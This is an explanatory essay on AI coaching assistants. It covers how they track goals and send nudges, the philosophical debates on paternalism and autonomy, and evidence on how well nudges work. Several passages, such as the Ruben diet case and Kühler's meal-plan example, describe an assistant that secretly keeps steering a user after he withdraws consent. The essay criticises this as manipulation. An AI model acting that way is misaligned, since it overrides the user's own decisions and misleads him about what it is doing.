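# Personal AI assistants that nudge users toward self-improvement: paternalism, wellbeing and impossible standards

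## What a coaching assistant is and how its feedback loop works

A coaching assistant is an AI system that stores a person's goals, tracks some of their behaviour and gives feedback meant to change it. It usually covers sleep, exercise, food, spending or phone use. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it also sends notifications, comments or questions that the user did not ask for. Step counters have done a crude version of this for years, and in 2026 several large technology companies went further. In May, Google (2026) released a coach worldwide that asks new users about their goals, accepts photos of meals and sends unrequested suggestions. Samsung opened a health chatbot to some US users in July, as Holt reported in *Samsung aims to help you make more sense of health data* (2026). OpenAI's pages *Health in ChatGPT* and *Finances in ChatGPT* describe how ChatGPT can read a user's medical records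 and bank transactions. It is still unclear whether these products leave their users better off, and much depends on how they are designed.

### One day with an assistant

Judith, 43, dispatches trucks for a freight company in Ohio. She and her assistant are fictional, but the assistant combines functions that separate products offer in late 2026. In the spring she gave it five goals: sleep seven hours, walk more (her doctor had mentioned her blood pressure), cook at home most nights, save $3,000 towards a new roof, and stop watching videos in bed.

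One Wednesday in November her watch records five hours and fifty minutes of sleep. At seven the assistant points out that this is her third short night in a row and suggests an easier day. At 10:50 the watch vibrates because she has taken only 140 steps since ten. She is on the phone with a driver stuck outside Toledo and ignores it. At lunch she photographs a plate of leftover pasta, and the assistant logs an estimate of 700 calories without comment. At four it suggests a walk. The rain has just stopped, and she goes out for fifteen minutes. On the way home she pays $38 for Thai food, half of it for a neighbour who will pay her back. That brings her restaurant spending for the week to $94, over the $80 limit she set herself, and the assistant saves its comment for Sunday's review. At 11:25 p.m., after she has watched videos in bed for fifty minutes, the assistant reminds her that she wanted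 to put her phone away by eleven. Irritated, she swipes the message away and watches for another twenty minutes. She ends the day with 7,300 steps, short of the 7,500 target.

### The loop, step by step

Everything the assistant did that day was part of a repeating cycle that begins with sensing. Sensors are taking more frequent measurements. In September, Apple (2026) announced watches that measure heart rate every five seconds, all day. But a sensor or an account feed records only traces of behaviour, and the software has to infer the rest. The bank feed shows $38 spent at a Thai restaurant but doesn't show that a neighbour was involved. OpenAI warns that a spending breakdown may count reimbursements, transfers or duplicate pending charges as spending. An error at this point carries through to every later step, so on Sunday Judith will get an unfair remark about her takeaways.

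The software uses these records to build a model of the user, which is whatever it stores about Judith to predict or interpret what she does. The model can be as small as her average step count or as large as months of notes on her conversations.

The goal is what Judith said she wanted, to walk more. A watch cannot measure "more", so a target rule turns the goal into a number and revises that number over time. Under Judith's rule, the target rises by 250 steps if she reaches it on at least five days in a week, and otherwise stays the same. She reached it on four days last week, so it stayed at 7,500.

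At certain moments the software then decides whether to send a message. On Wednesday it twice chose not to, over the pasta and over the Thai food. If it does send one, it chooses the wording and the channel, such as a vibration, a line on the lockscreen or a question in a chat. Judith responds by walking, ignoring the message, swiping or typing back. The software then updates its model of her, and perhaps her target, and the cycle starts again.

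The update is hard because the same response can have different causes. A swipe at 11:25 could mean that the message was unwelcome, badly timed, or annoying because it was correct, and the software logs the same swipe each time. Judith took her walk at four after the suggestion, but the rain had just stopped and she might have gone anyway.

### Three kinds of product

The simplest products are rule-based trackers with notifications. According to Google's *What are the reminders on my Fitbit device*, the default goal is 250 steps in every hour from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., seven days a week. If the wearer is short, the device vibrates ten minutes before the hour ends, as at 10:50. Spinning does not count, because it involves no steps. Extra steps in the next hour do not make up for a missed goal. Users can change the hours or switch the reminders off, and on the Pixel Watch 4 they are off by default.

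Rules can also use a person's own history. Moment, an app that Specker Sullivan and Reiner (2019) discuss in *Digital Wellness and Persuasive Technologies*, tracks how often users pick up their phones and for how long, sets a threshold from their past behaviour and sends alerts about the day's total. Rules can take in a lot of data too. Apple's new readiness score combines recent activity, vital signs and sleep into a number from 0 to 10, with one of four fixed recommendations from "Recover" to "Go For It". A simple rule like Fitbit's is predictable, since Judith can work out exactly why her watch vibrated, but it fires whether she is idle or dealing with a stranded driver.

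Other apps use machine learning to adapt their notifications. A well-documented example is HeartSteps, a research app that encourages walking. Its algorithm decides five times a day whether to send an activity suggestion, according to *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025). *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes this loop in the notation of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software learns from the results of its own actions. At each decision time $t$, the app observes a state $S_t$, such as the time of day, location, weather and recent activity. It then takes an action $A_t$, either sending a suggestion or not, and receives a reward $R_t$. The reward might be the number of steps that follow, how the person feels about exercise, or how much they use the app. These are very different goals, and the software will get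 better at producing whichever one its designers choose.

*A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) identifies the HeartSteps algorithm as a contextual bandit with Thompson sampling. The software estimates how a person responds to suggestions in each kind of situation and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. To make a decision, it draws one value at random from the range that the data still allow and sends the suggestion if that value favours sending. If the data so far make it 70% likely that Judith walks more with a suggestion than without one on dry weekdays at four, the app will send one on about 70% of such afternoons. The afternoons without a suggestion show how much she walks unprompted, which is needed to judge whether the suggestions have any effect.

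This kind of learning involves sending some messages as experiments, and *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* notes that intervening too often burdens people, makes them stop noticing the messages and drives them away. Similar algorithms decide twice a day whether to prompt people about brushing their teeth or about cannabis use. Commercial apps operate on a far larger scale. Duolingo, the language-learning company, has released data on 200 million practice reminders sent over 35 days, recording which template each user got and whether that user "converted" within two hours. Apps like these can learn a good deal from what they observe, but they can't ask Judith why she ignored their messages.

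Assistants built on large language models can ask users questions and remember the answers. With permission, ChatGPT reads records from US hospital systems and data from Apple Health, including what many other wearables store there. OpenAI says ChatGPT may send an update unasked when new records arrive or when a new trend appears in the Apple Health data. If a user mentions that she is working on her sleep because of an early shift, ChatGPT can bring up that goal in later conversations. Its finance feature sorts spending into categories, lists subscriptions, answers questions about budgets and stores savings goals. The health and finance features are open to free and paying users in the United States. ChatGPT cannot alter a hospital record or write to Apple Health, and it cannot move money or pay a bill through the finance feature. Apple has promised a redesigned Health app for later in 2026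 that will make personalised suggestions, such as a better wind-down routine after a run of late nights.

A research system shows the whole feedback loop more usefully than a commercial one. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise app from Stanford and publishes its code and prompts. The app's chatbot first asks about the user's motives, past attempts and obstacles, then proposes a plan for the week, such as a 20-minute walk at 8 a.m. on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. After each conversation, the software writes a dated summary and includes it in every later conversation, so the model of the user is partly a file of notes in English. The language model's instructions contain the rule for adjusting targets. If a user completes the week's plan but still exercises less than health guidelines recommend, the chatbot suggests doing slightly more. If a user falls short,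 it asks what got in the way and offers something easier or a different time. Before a reply is sent, filters check it for five kinds of harm, including unsafe exertion and support for disordered eating, and the software rewrites any reply that fails.

The language model mostly adds context. If Judith's mother is in hospital this week, Judith can tell the assistant, whereas a step counter has no way to record it. But the three kinds of product overlap more than their marketing suggests. Bloom's language model writes the notifications, but they go out on a fixed schedule: every morning, every evening and fifteen minutes after each planned activity. Fluent wording is therefore not evidence that an assistant has learned when not to send a notification.

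### Nudges, paternalism, autonomy and wellbeing

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that steers people while leaving every option open and about as easy to choose as before. Specker Sullivan and Reiner give the example of Gmail, which moves a neglected email back to the top of the inbox after three days and asks whether the user wants to reply. Judith's bedtime message is also a nudge, since she can dismiss it with one swipe. A lock that kept her out of the video app until morning would not be a nudge.

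Paternalism means interfering with or steering someone's choice for their own good without their agreement. A doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare the patient's feelings is acting paternalistically. A nudge can be paternalistic too, but Judith asked for help with her phone at night, so by this definition the 11:25 message isn't. It would be paternalistic if the assistant began commenting on her weight, which she has never raised. Specker Sullivan and Reiner summarise the view of some philosophers who object instead to the distrust a paternalist shows by replacing another person's judgement with their own. Even a polite message can do that. They add that most phone notifications are not even paternalistic, because their purpose is to capture attention rather than to benefit the user.

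Autonomy is acting on reasons and goals that one recognises as one's own, with a real ability to refuse. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes over weeks and longer, including mood, mental health and functioning, as distinct from pleasure in the moment. Judith enjoyed her videos, but she will be tired on Thursday. Her irritation at the message also counts, and if it recurs every night for a year, it may matter more than the lost twenty minutes.

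Much of the research on coaching software takes its measures from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards. It holds that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, the sense that one's actions are one's own; competence, the sense of being effective at what one does; and relatedness, the sense of being close to others and mattering to them. The theory predicts that people feel better and keep up a behaviour for longer when their circumstances satisfy these needs, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. A target that Judith can reach ought to support her sense of competence, and one she misses by 200 steps every night ought to wear it down. Autonomy in this theory is a feeling, which can be mistaken. Judith might feel entirely free while her assistant steers her towards a goal that its maker chose.

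### The hope and the worry

People often fail to do what they themselves want to do, and coaching assistants are meant to help. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, gives some reasons for this failure: learning takes effort, attention is scarce, and people under pressure make choices that don't match what they value on reflection. The note also describes imagined tools, including "guardian angels" that would warn people who are about to do something they could seriously regret. Human coaches already help, but few people can afford one. Jörke and colleagues point out that a quarter of adults worldwide, and nearly half of Americans, get less exercise than guidelines recommend. Not all of them want to exercise more, but for those who do, like Judith, an inexpensive assistant that is available at 11:25 p.m. could be the only coach they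 ever have.

The worry begins with constant judgement, because an assistant that watches five parts of a person's life always has something to remark on. Google added a way to hide its coach's comments in August 2026, after users complained. One complaint, in the words of TechRadar's *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach*, was that the coach "inanely comments on things you've already done". In the same month, *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love* (Bhatia, 2026) credited the app with large improvements but found that its AI still remembered too much. In a study cited by Jörke and colleagues, users of a coach from WHOOP, a maker of fitness bands, complained of generic answers and too much emphasis on performance.

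Judgement of that kind is partly a design choice. In a four-week trial with 54 people, Jörke and colleagues compared the coaching app Bloom with a version that had no language model. People with the full version reported more self-compassion when they missed a goal. They were no more active than the others, but the trial was too small to establish whether the language model affects activity. They also spent more than five times as long in the app, and the researchers note the risk of attachment and overreliance.

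Users could also become dependent in a less obvious way. Specker Sullivan and Reiner argue that people may come to distrust their own judgement if others keep overriding it, and that steering individual decisions doesn't teach people to reflect on past choices or foresee the effects of new ones. Judith could sleep better all winter without learning to decide for herself when to put the phone down.

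Several targets can together set a standard that nobody can meet, even if none of them is harsh. Suppose Judith meets each of her five targets on 80% of days, which most people would call doing well, and success on one doesn't affect her chances on the others. She will meet all five on $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of days. On the remaining days, an assistant that comments on every miss will tell her that she has fallen short.

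## Deciding whose goals the assistant serves

Judith picked her five goals herself, but the company and its software set details she never asked for, such as a target of 7,500 steps and a remark about her takeaways on Sundays. Each of these details pushes her a little in some direction. The best-known theory of when such pushing is acceptable is libertarian paternalism, which the law professor Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler set out in the early 2000s.

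### Libertarian paternalism and its test

Many more workers save for a pension when employers enrol them automatically and let them opt out than when they have to sign up. Sunstein and Thaler (2003) draw on such findings in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* and conclude that institutions may steer people towards choices that improve their lives, so long as people remain free to choose otherwise. They use "paternalism" broadly, for any attempt to influence people's choices for their own benefit, even one they have agreed to.

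Their central argument is that somebody usually has to influence what people choose. Suppose the director of a cafeteria notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She could put first the food she thinks is best for them, arrange it at random, try to make everyone as fat as possible, or offer what people would choose on their own. If the order of the dishes decides what people take, she can't follow the last option, though it sounds the most respectful, because customers have no independent choice for her to copy. In that case, she may as well pick an order that does some good.

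A coaching assistant that lists dinner ideas is in the same position, since it has to put some dish first. Unprompted messages are different because the assistant can choose not to send them. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, also doubts that nudging is inevitable in any interesting sense. Sunstein counts even a romantic moon as part of the "architecture" of a choice, and Koralus replies that one might as well call the uncharted Amazon garden architecture.

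Any steering that is allowed needs a limit, and Thaler and Sunstein's is that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) applies this test to easy cases. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets, so he welcomes his doctor's text reminders. Joan drinks more than she wants to, and cuts down after her university tells her how little most students drink. Both wanted the result beforehand and approve of it afterwards.

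Sunstein's model for this kind of help is a GPS device. The driver chooses the destination and the device chooses the route. Sunstein calls this means paternalism. Ends paternalism would choose the destination too. In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein, the economist Sugden (2017) objects that if every road atlas and hired gardener is paternalistic, the word no longer means anything. Sugden seems right about the GPS, because a driver who switches it on has agreed to take directions. In the narrower sense of paternalism, which requires a lack of agreement, means paternalism is pursuing a person's own goal by a method the person never accepted. An assistant would be doing this if it turned Judith's screen grey at eleven every night because she wants more sleep, but had never asked her about it.

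### What the test leaves open

Some people have no settled preference before they are nudged. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with thin coverage. She likes it and keeps it, but she would also have liked and kept the expensive plan if her employer had chosen that one. Her approval therefore doesn't settle which plan the employer should choose, and Sunstein accepts that someone has to ask directly which would be better for her. The test still rules out plans that she would dislike. But Sunstein also recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother. Similarly, a year of prompts about steps may well have made Judith care about steps.

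Judith's approval might not last, either. Sugden discusses another of Sunstein's cases, in which a patient named Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses what he could lose without it. Sunstein assumes that Thomas will be content with his decision, but Sugden points out that Thomas might read a website stressing the risks on his way to the operating theatre and wish he had refused. Judith might likewise judge her assistant differently at work on Monday than during its own Sunday review.

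*Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (Sugden, 2016), an earlier paper by the same economist, argues that "as judged by themselves" has two meanings and that Thaler and Sunstein switch between them. On one reading, the phrase refers to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control. No such person exists to consult, so in practice experts substitute their own opinion, reasoning that because obesity is bad for people, obese people must be making a mistake by their own standards. On the other reading, the phrase refers to people who know at the time that they are acting against their own judgement. Thaler's dinner guests are an example, since they thanked him when he took away a bowl of cashews they had been eating.

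Sugden suspects that fewer people are like the guests than economists think. He imagines asking Jane, who is overweight, why she picks cake over fruit despite medical advice. She might say that she can't resist it, that she doesn't care about living to a great age, that expert advice keeps changing, or that she doesn't believe in being obsessive about her resolutions. Only the first answer describes a failure of self-control. Sunstein, however, asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small, and 70% said they did. Sugden replies that this is a very low bar, and that the question opened with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He thinks a better measure is how many people restrain themselves when they can. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers could press a "panic button" to lock themselves out for a fixed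 period, and about 3,000 accounts were locked each week, or one for every 900 users.

We can't infer much from either figure about coaching assistants, whose users have already asked for some help. These users probably resemble the dinner guests when it comes to the goals they typed in, but the assistant is guessing about everything else.

The guessing leads to a second objection, that the people who design nudges don't know enough. Crooked Timber's *Nudge and Democracy* (2011) excerpts an argument that Thaler and Sunstein give ordinary people no way to comment on the experts' prescriptions, which leaves the experts with no systematic way to find their own errors. As an example, Koralus cites research in which warning labels on sugary drinks had only a small effect on people with self-control problems, whom they were meant to help, and a larger effect on people without such problems, who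 disliked the labels. A conversational assistant has an advantage over a label because Judith can tell it that it is wrong, but this helps her only if the software treats her reply as a correction rather than as resistance to overcome.

A third objection is that many nudges are deceptive. *Hypernudge* (Yeung, 2016) defines an autonomous decision as one that a person can justify by reasons they have identified and endorsed. Many nudges rely on mental habits that people don't notice, such as taking the first dish in the line. On this view, that is a kind of deception, and it is disrespectful even when the aim is good. *Misconceptions about nudges* replies that nudges preserve choice and that many of them, such as calorie labels and reminders, help people choose for themselves. This is a good defence of Judith's 11:25 message, which reminds her of something she decided. It would not cover a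 message telling her that "most people your age" are already asleep, if the software had picked the phrase only because it makes her anxious.

### When the nudger learns

Yeung compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. The hump slows down every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, calculates another from the car's new position and the latest traffic. Yeung calls this second kind of steering a hypernudge. It runs a continuous, personal feedback loop like the one in Judith's assistant. It also adjusts to trends in the whole population and sends data back to its designers, who can use them for other purposes.

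So if Judith ignores a suggestion to walk, the next day's may come at a different hour or mention her blood pressure. She doesn't see the versions of the message that the software rejected, or what it has learned about the wording she finds hard to ignore. The designers can also reach a great many people at once. Yeung cites an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users, without telling them, to test whether emotions spread between people.

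Yeung argues that notices and consent forms don't make this kind of influence legitimate. In Judith's case, one reason is that neither she nor the company could have said, when she signed up, what the software would discover about her by November. Koralus adds that personalised steering is hard for the public to criticise. Anyone can photograph a warning label and complain about it, but if every user gets a different message, people have no shared example to argue over.

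It is also less clear who is steering the user. *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps* (Kühler, 2021) argues that an app can itself be the paternalist. Kühler starts from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's version of the usual definition of paternalism, in which the paternalist must believe that the interference will do the other person good. Software has no beliefs or intentions, so Kühler loosens the definition to include goal-directed behaviour that follows some measurable standard of health. The apps also meet the interference condition, since they exist to influence decisions.

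Kühler argues that people who choose to install an app haven't consented to everything it later does. For example, an app might plan a user's meals and, without telling her, leave out certain foods because of a pattern in her health data. She can't have consented to an omission she doesn't know about. Similarly, someone who lets a friend give advice could still object if the friend hid good options from them.

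The assistant can arguably be paternalistic even though the company's engineers supplied its standard of health. Kühler compares the case to parents who tell an older child to watch a younger one. The parents may be ultimately responsible, but the older child is still bossing the younger one about. For the user, the point about consent matters more than whether the assistant or the company is called the paternalist, and it holds in either case.

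Personalisation could also make nudging more respectful. In *AI-enhanced nudging in public policy* (2025), Calboli and Engelen argue that AI can help to identify what each person wants and which techniques each person responds to, so that nudges serve people's own ends more closely. But they predict that such nudges will be less effective in public policy than in commerce, and that the consequences of using them there will be more serious. A shop that misjudges a customer may lose a sale, whereas a health service that misjudges a patient could steer her away from treatment she needs. In commerce, the seller's aims may differ from the buyer's, and Calboli and Engelen also propose ways for consumers and regulators to respond to private nudging. Knowing which techniques work on a person is different from knowing what she wants, because it helps whoever is steering her, whether or not they share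 her goals.

### Whether outsourcing weakens autonomy

Danaher takes a calmer view in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, which first considers whether people who hand over mental work lose the ability to do it. There is some evidence that they do. In one experiment, people solved a logic puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river, some with on-screen prompts and some without. Those with prompts were quicker at first, but in the long run those without solved the puzzle more efficiently, made fewer wrong moves, and remembered the solution better eight months later.

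Danaher accepts that skills fade but asks whether the lost skill was worth keeping. Danaher finds budgeting mind-numbing, and since the bank began automatically sorting customers' spending and suggesting budgets, Danaher has stopped trying to keep track and saves more money. The resulting rule is to avoid an assistant when the task is valuable in itself, losing the ability would affect many parts of life, and the practical benefit is slight. By that rule, Judith can let a watch count her steps, but she should be more careful about letting it tell her whether she is tired, because she needs to be able to notice that herself in every part of her life.

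Danaher assesses the threat to autonomy using three conditions from the philosopher Joseph Raz. People must choose for reasons they can understand, have enough worthwhile options, and be free from coercion and manipulation. An assistant threatens the first condition only if people defer to it without thinking. It may improve the second, because most people have too many options and need someone to filter them. The third is most at risk, since software could slowly give people preferences that aren't their own, or make them feel guilty about being 2,000 steps short of a target. But Danaher points out that nobody's preferences are entirely their own. Churches and states have shaped people's choices for centuries, often more harshly, and Yeung's hypernudge differs from an ordinary nudge only in degree. Danaher concludes that assistants pose no special threat to autonomy in general, though manipulation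 is a real risk that individuals can't fully deal with without regulation.

This argument is persuasive for budgeting and choosing films, but weaker for an assistant that sends unasked messages about how to live. Danaher relies on the user's own judgement as a safeguard, because nobody else can overrule a person's verdict on whether a choice made them happy, and anyone who is unhappy with an assistant can stop using it. But Mary would have been happy with either health plan, and Judith's happiness with the result won't show whether an assistant has changed what she cares about.

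### Rival ideals

"As judged by themselves" leaves so much open that designers need a more specific aim. One candidate is later endorsement, which means the assistant should steer people towards whatever they will approve of after time to reflect. Sunstein comes closest to this, treating approval after the event as highly relevant to whether a nudge has improved someone's life. This standard fits the 11:25 message, which irritates Judith at night but may please her on Thursday. However, the steering itself can produce the approval. A defender could therefore ask for more evidence than the user's contentment. Sunstein suggests looking at what informed people typically pick when they choose actively, and an assistant could also explain to Judith how it had steered her before asking what she thought of it. Even then, people are sometimes glad of interference that they had every right to refuse.

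Koralus would replace steering with questions. The aim is what Koralus calls erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it after considering the other questions that bear on it. For example, someone in a hurry usually orders fish and vegetables from a delivery app, and would order the same after careful thought. A banner about today's most popular dish makes him worry that he is missing out, so he orders that instead. Koralus's model for a better system is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students have faced the important questions and doesn't mind if they reach a different answer. At 11:25 such an assistant might ask Judith whether the next video is worth being tired for, and drop the matter if she says yes.

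Questions can also steer users. "Are you sure you want to eat that?" is a reprimand phrased as a question. Koralus concedes this and requires that the system really be trying to help the user reach a view that will last, but a user has no easy way to check whether it is. Questions also take effort to answer, and Judith has little to spare at that hour. Koralus allows for this too, noting that someone enjoying dinner with friends has no duty to consider whether there is a better dinner elsewhere. A Socratic assistant would therefore have to be quiet most of the time.

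Other researchers would teach people to manage without being steered. In *Boosting*, Herzog and Hertwig describe an approach that builds people's agency, self-control and ability to make informed decisions, and argue that human decision-making is less flawed than the case for nudging assumes. A boosting assistant might help Judith discover that she goes to sleep earlier when her phone charges in the kitchen, and then stop the reminders. Specker Sullivan and Reiner defend a related idea called "maternalism", which is influence that benefits a person and strengthens her ability to decide, even though she never explicitly agreed to it. They model it on nurses, teachers and coaches, and think it acceptable only within a trusting relationship that has been close and long enough for the helper to know what will benefit the person. An assistant that has stored notes on a user for months meets the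 condition of length, but it may not have her trust or understand what would benefit her.

The best argument against boosting is Danaher's bank example. Some people don't want to become good at budgeting and would rather have it done for them. An assistant that insists on teaching them sets self-reliance as their goal without asking them.

The simplest ideal is to do what the user says. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, discuss a model of this kind by Newman and colleagues, in which a human sets a goal and a robot helps achieve it. They find the model too broad because it counts help as assistance even if the goal has little to do with the person's wellbeing, and because it sets no moral limits on the means. In their view, real assistance advances the plans that matter to a person and respects that person's basic rights. Supporters of deference can fairly ask who decides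 which plans matter, since an assistant that ranks its user's goals is becoming paternalistic again. A harder problem for deference is that a user's instructions sometimes contradict each other.

### The diet in January and in March

Suppose that on 2 January a man named Ruben asks his assistant to hold him to a diet, with no sugar on weekdays and no second helpings, and tells it not to let him back out. In mid-March he tells it to leave him alone about food.

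Thaler and Sunstein describe self-control as a struggle between a "planner", who cares about the long term, and a "doer", who faces the temptation. Ruben's second message, in March, could come from either, though it is natural to see him as the planner in January and the doer in March. If he sends it at nine in the evening with a cake in front of him, and has regretted similar messages before, the doer may well have written it. If he sends it on a quiet Sunday, after ten weeks of being hungry and bad-tempered at dinner, he is planning again, and he knows more than he did in January. The resolution itself may have been the mistake, since people in a calm state often fail to foresee how strong a temptation will be, as Sugden notes. Or Ruben may be like Jane, and not believe in being obsessive about resolutions.

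His considered view in March should therefore outrank the one from January, because it is more recent and he is the one who has to live on the diet. The January instruction now applies only to what he would still call a lapse.

Ruben's consent in January was also limited. By Kühler's reasoning, it covered the reminders he could expect, such as a note about sugar on a Wednesday, but not what the software learned in February, for example that he responds when it brings up his father's heart attack. He also didn't set an end date. Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, but only until the ship had passed the Sirens. The gamblers' panic button also works for a fixed period. If Ruben had said "until Easter, and if I ask you to stop, check with me again the next morning", one follow-up question would be part of his own plan. But if an open-ended request bound him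 for good, he would have signed away the ability to refuse, without which he has no autonomy.

A deferential assistant stops sending Ruben food messages at once, without asking why. A libertarian paternalist would stop them too, because the theory depends on the freedom to opt out, but might preselect a two-week pause while making a permanent stop just as easy to choose. Koralus's assistant asks only whether Ruben is giving up the diet or just the messages, and accepts his answer. A boosting assistant offers once to help him write a weekly plan that he can follow alone.

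Later endorsement gives the least clear guidance, because the assistant has to predict whether Ruben will be glad in June that it persisted. If he has thanked it for persisting before, it has some grounds to try once more. Otherwise it is guessing, and further persuasion could help produce the approval that would later seem to justify it.

So the positions differ over one or two messages at most. The sensible design is for the assistant to stop nudging immediately and ask any question in the same reply. If a doctor prescribed the diet, the assistant has a reason to mention the risk once, but not to keep nudging. It also has to stop completely, because if it no longer mentions the diet but still leaves desserts out of the recipes it suggests, it is keeping Ruben on the January diet without his knowledge.

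### Questions to ask about a message

Four questions help to tell support from paternalism and manipulation. They apply to a whole feature as well as to a single message.

1. Would it still work if the user knew exactly how it worked and why it was sent? If it depends on concealment or on exploiting a weakness, it is manipulation, even when the goal is the user's own. The hidden desserts fail here.
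2. Is it meant to benefit the user? If it mainly serves the company, it is not paternalism of any kind, and the company can't defend it as care.
3. Does the user hold this goal now? If not, and the assistant steers towards it anyway for the user's own good, that is ends paternalism. Comments on Judith's weight would be an example, and so would openly continuing Ruben's diet.
4. Has the user agreed to this way of pursuing the goal, and can he or she still call it off? If so, it is support, like the bedtime reminder that Judith asked for. If not, it is means paternalism, like the screen that turns grey at eleven.

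## How far nudges and AI coaching change behaviour

Judith received four messages that Wednesday and clearly acted on only one, which suggested a walk. She might have taken the walk anyway. If such messages rarely change what people do, their paternalism matters less, and the main remaining concern is how much they annoy people. Researchers have run hundreds of studies of nudges but far fewer good studies of AI coaching.

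### The average nudge

In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results from 212 publications on nudging and reported an average effect of d = 0.43. The statistic d, known as Cohen's d, compares the difference between two groups with how much people ordinarily differ from one another:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of the nudged group} - \text{mean of the control group}}{\text{standard deviation within the groups}}$$

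If people's daily step counts had a standard deviation of 3,000, an effect size of 0.43 would be about 1,300 extra steps a day, or roughly 15 minutes of walking. A randomly chosen person who was nudged would walk further than a randomly chosen one who wasn't about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the nudge had no effect.

That would be a very good result for a cheap message, but publication bias probably inflates it. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that finds none, and this distorts the published results of small studies most. With 25 people in each group, an effect usually has to reach about d = 0.57 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.1, most studies of that size would find nothing significant, and the few that did would overstate the effect more than fivefold. With 1,000 people in each group, the threshold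 falls to about 0.09, so significant results would exaggerate the effect much less.

Analysts therefore check whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. In the nudging data, small studies report much larger effects. Mertens and colleagues noticed this and estimated that the true average could be as low as 0.08 if the bias was severe, but they kept 0.43 as their main finding.

Two letters in the same journal disputed that choice. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) combined many statistical models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better, and got a corrected average effect of 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three other corrections and got −0.01, 0.07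 and 0.08. At an effect of 0.04, the 1,300 extra steps shrink to 120.

The title of the first letter overstates its results. Across all nudges, the data fitted a small average effect about as well as no average effect. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average effect rose to 0.11, with weak evidence that it was above zero.

Their breakdown by type of nudge matters more for coaching assistants. Nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, had a corrected average effect of 0.12, but the interval ran up to 0.43, so the size of their effect remains an open question. Nudges that provide information averaged 0.00, and nudges that help people follow through, such as reminders, averaged 0.01. For both of these types, the evidence was against any average effect. Nearly everything Judith's assistant sends her is either information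 or a reminder.

### What the average hides

Some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. The true effects differ between studies by more than chance would explain, which statisticians call heterogeneity. Szaszi and colleagues point out that, even if the bias was severe, the original analysis implied that 95% of effects lay within 1.00 of the average in either direction. That range allows for nudges that help enormously and nudges that backfire badly, though publication bias may have produced some of the spread.

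In September 2026, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* argued that the near-zero averages depend on how the models correct for publication bias. The models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so if the centre of the curve is close to zero, nearly half of all nudges must backfire. About 91% of the results in the data are positive, and under this assumption the shortage of negative results means that researchers found them but never published them. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired.

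This is a good objection to treating zero as established. Replication Index then averages only the positive part of each fitted curve, which gives 0.26 for one model and 0.44 for the other. But the positive half of a bell curve averages above zero even when the whole curve is centred on zero. If the standard deviation is 0.3, that half averages 0.24, even though as many nudges do harm as do good. A designer can't ensure in advance that a nudge will fall in the positive half. Replication Index also used a method that doesn't assume a bell curve, and estimated an average of 0.37 among the positive results, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60, but this estimate also leaves out the nudges that backfired.

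Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #1* that the studies in the meta-analysis have too little in common for any average of their effects to mean much. The largest effect on food choices (d = 3.08) came from a study which found that people ate more pasta when a cafeteria made its portions 50% larger. Barbara Rolls, whose laboratory ran the study, told them that it did not involve a nudge. The largest effect of a reminder came from a study that randomly assigned 46 high-school students to receive either two texts a day about going to bed on time or none. The texts had no detectable effect on sleep across all the students, but the meta-analysis included only the result for the 20 white students (d = 1.18).

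The sleep study is closer to Judith's 11:25 message than a cafeteria is, and its overall result is discouraging. But the study was so small that it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

An effect of 0.43 is a poor forecast of what an assistant's reminder will do. A designer would do better to start by guessing an effect close to zero and revise that after a test, which could randomise individual messages, as HeartSteps does. A very small effect may still be worth having if the message is free to send and nobody minds it, though Judith does mind the message she gets at 11:25.

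Changing the choice itself looks more promising than commenting on it. Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as an exception to their general pessimism, and Simmons and colleagues point to the much higher number of organ donors where people have to opt out. With Judith's agreement, the assistant could switch her phone to a bedtime mode at eleven and let her turn it off with one tap. But we shouldn't expect this to work as well as defaults for organ donation or pension enrolment. Those work partly because people never get round to changing them, whereas Judith would face the choice again every night with a video already playing.

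### A year with an app or a human coach

Coaching combines many small pushes with a plan and a record of progress, so it might succeed where single reminders fail. The best test so far concerns prediabetes, in which blood sugar is above normal but below the diabetic range. The standard treatment in the United States is the Diabetes Prevention Program, a year-long course on diet, exercise and weight loss. Earlier trials showed that the course substantially reduces how many people develop diabetes. But according to ConscienHealth's *Can AI Replace Human Coaches for Diabetes Prevention?* (2025), there is only one programme for every 63,000 American adults with prediabetes.

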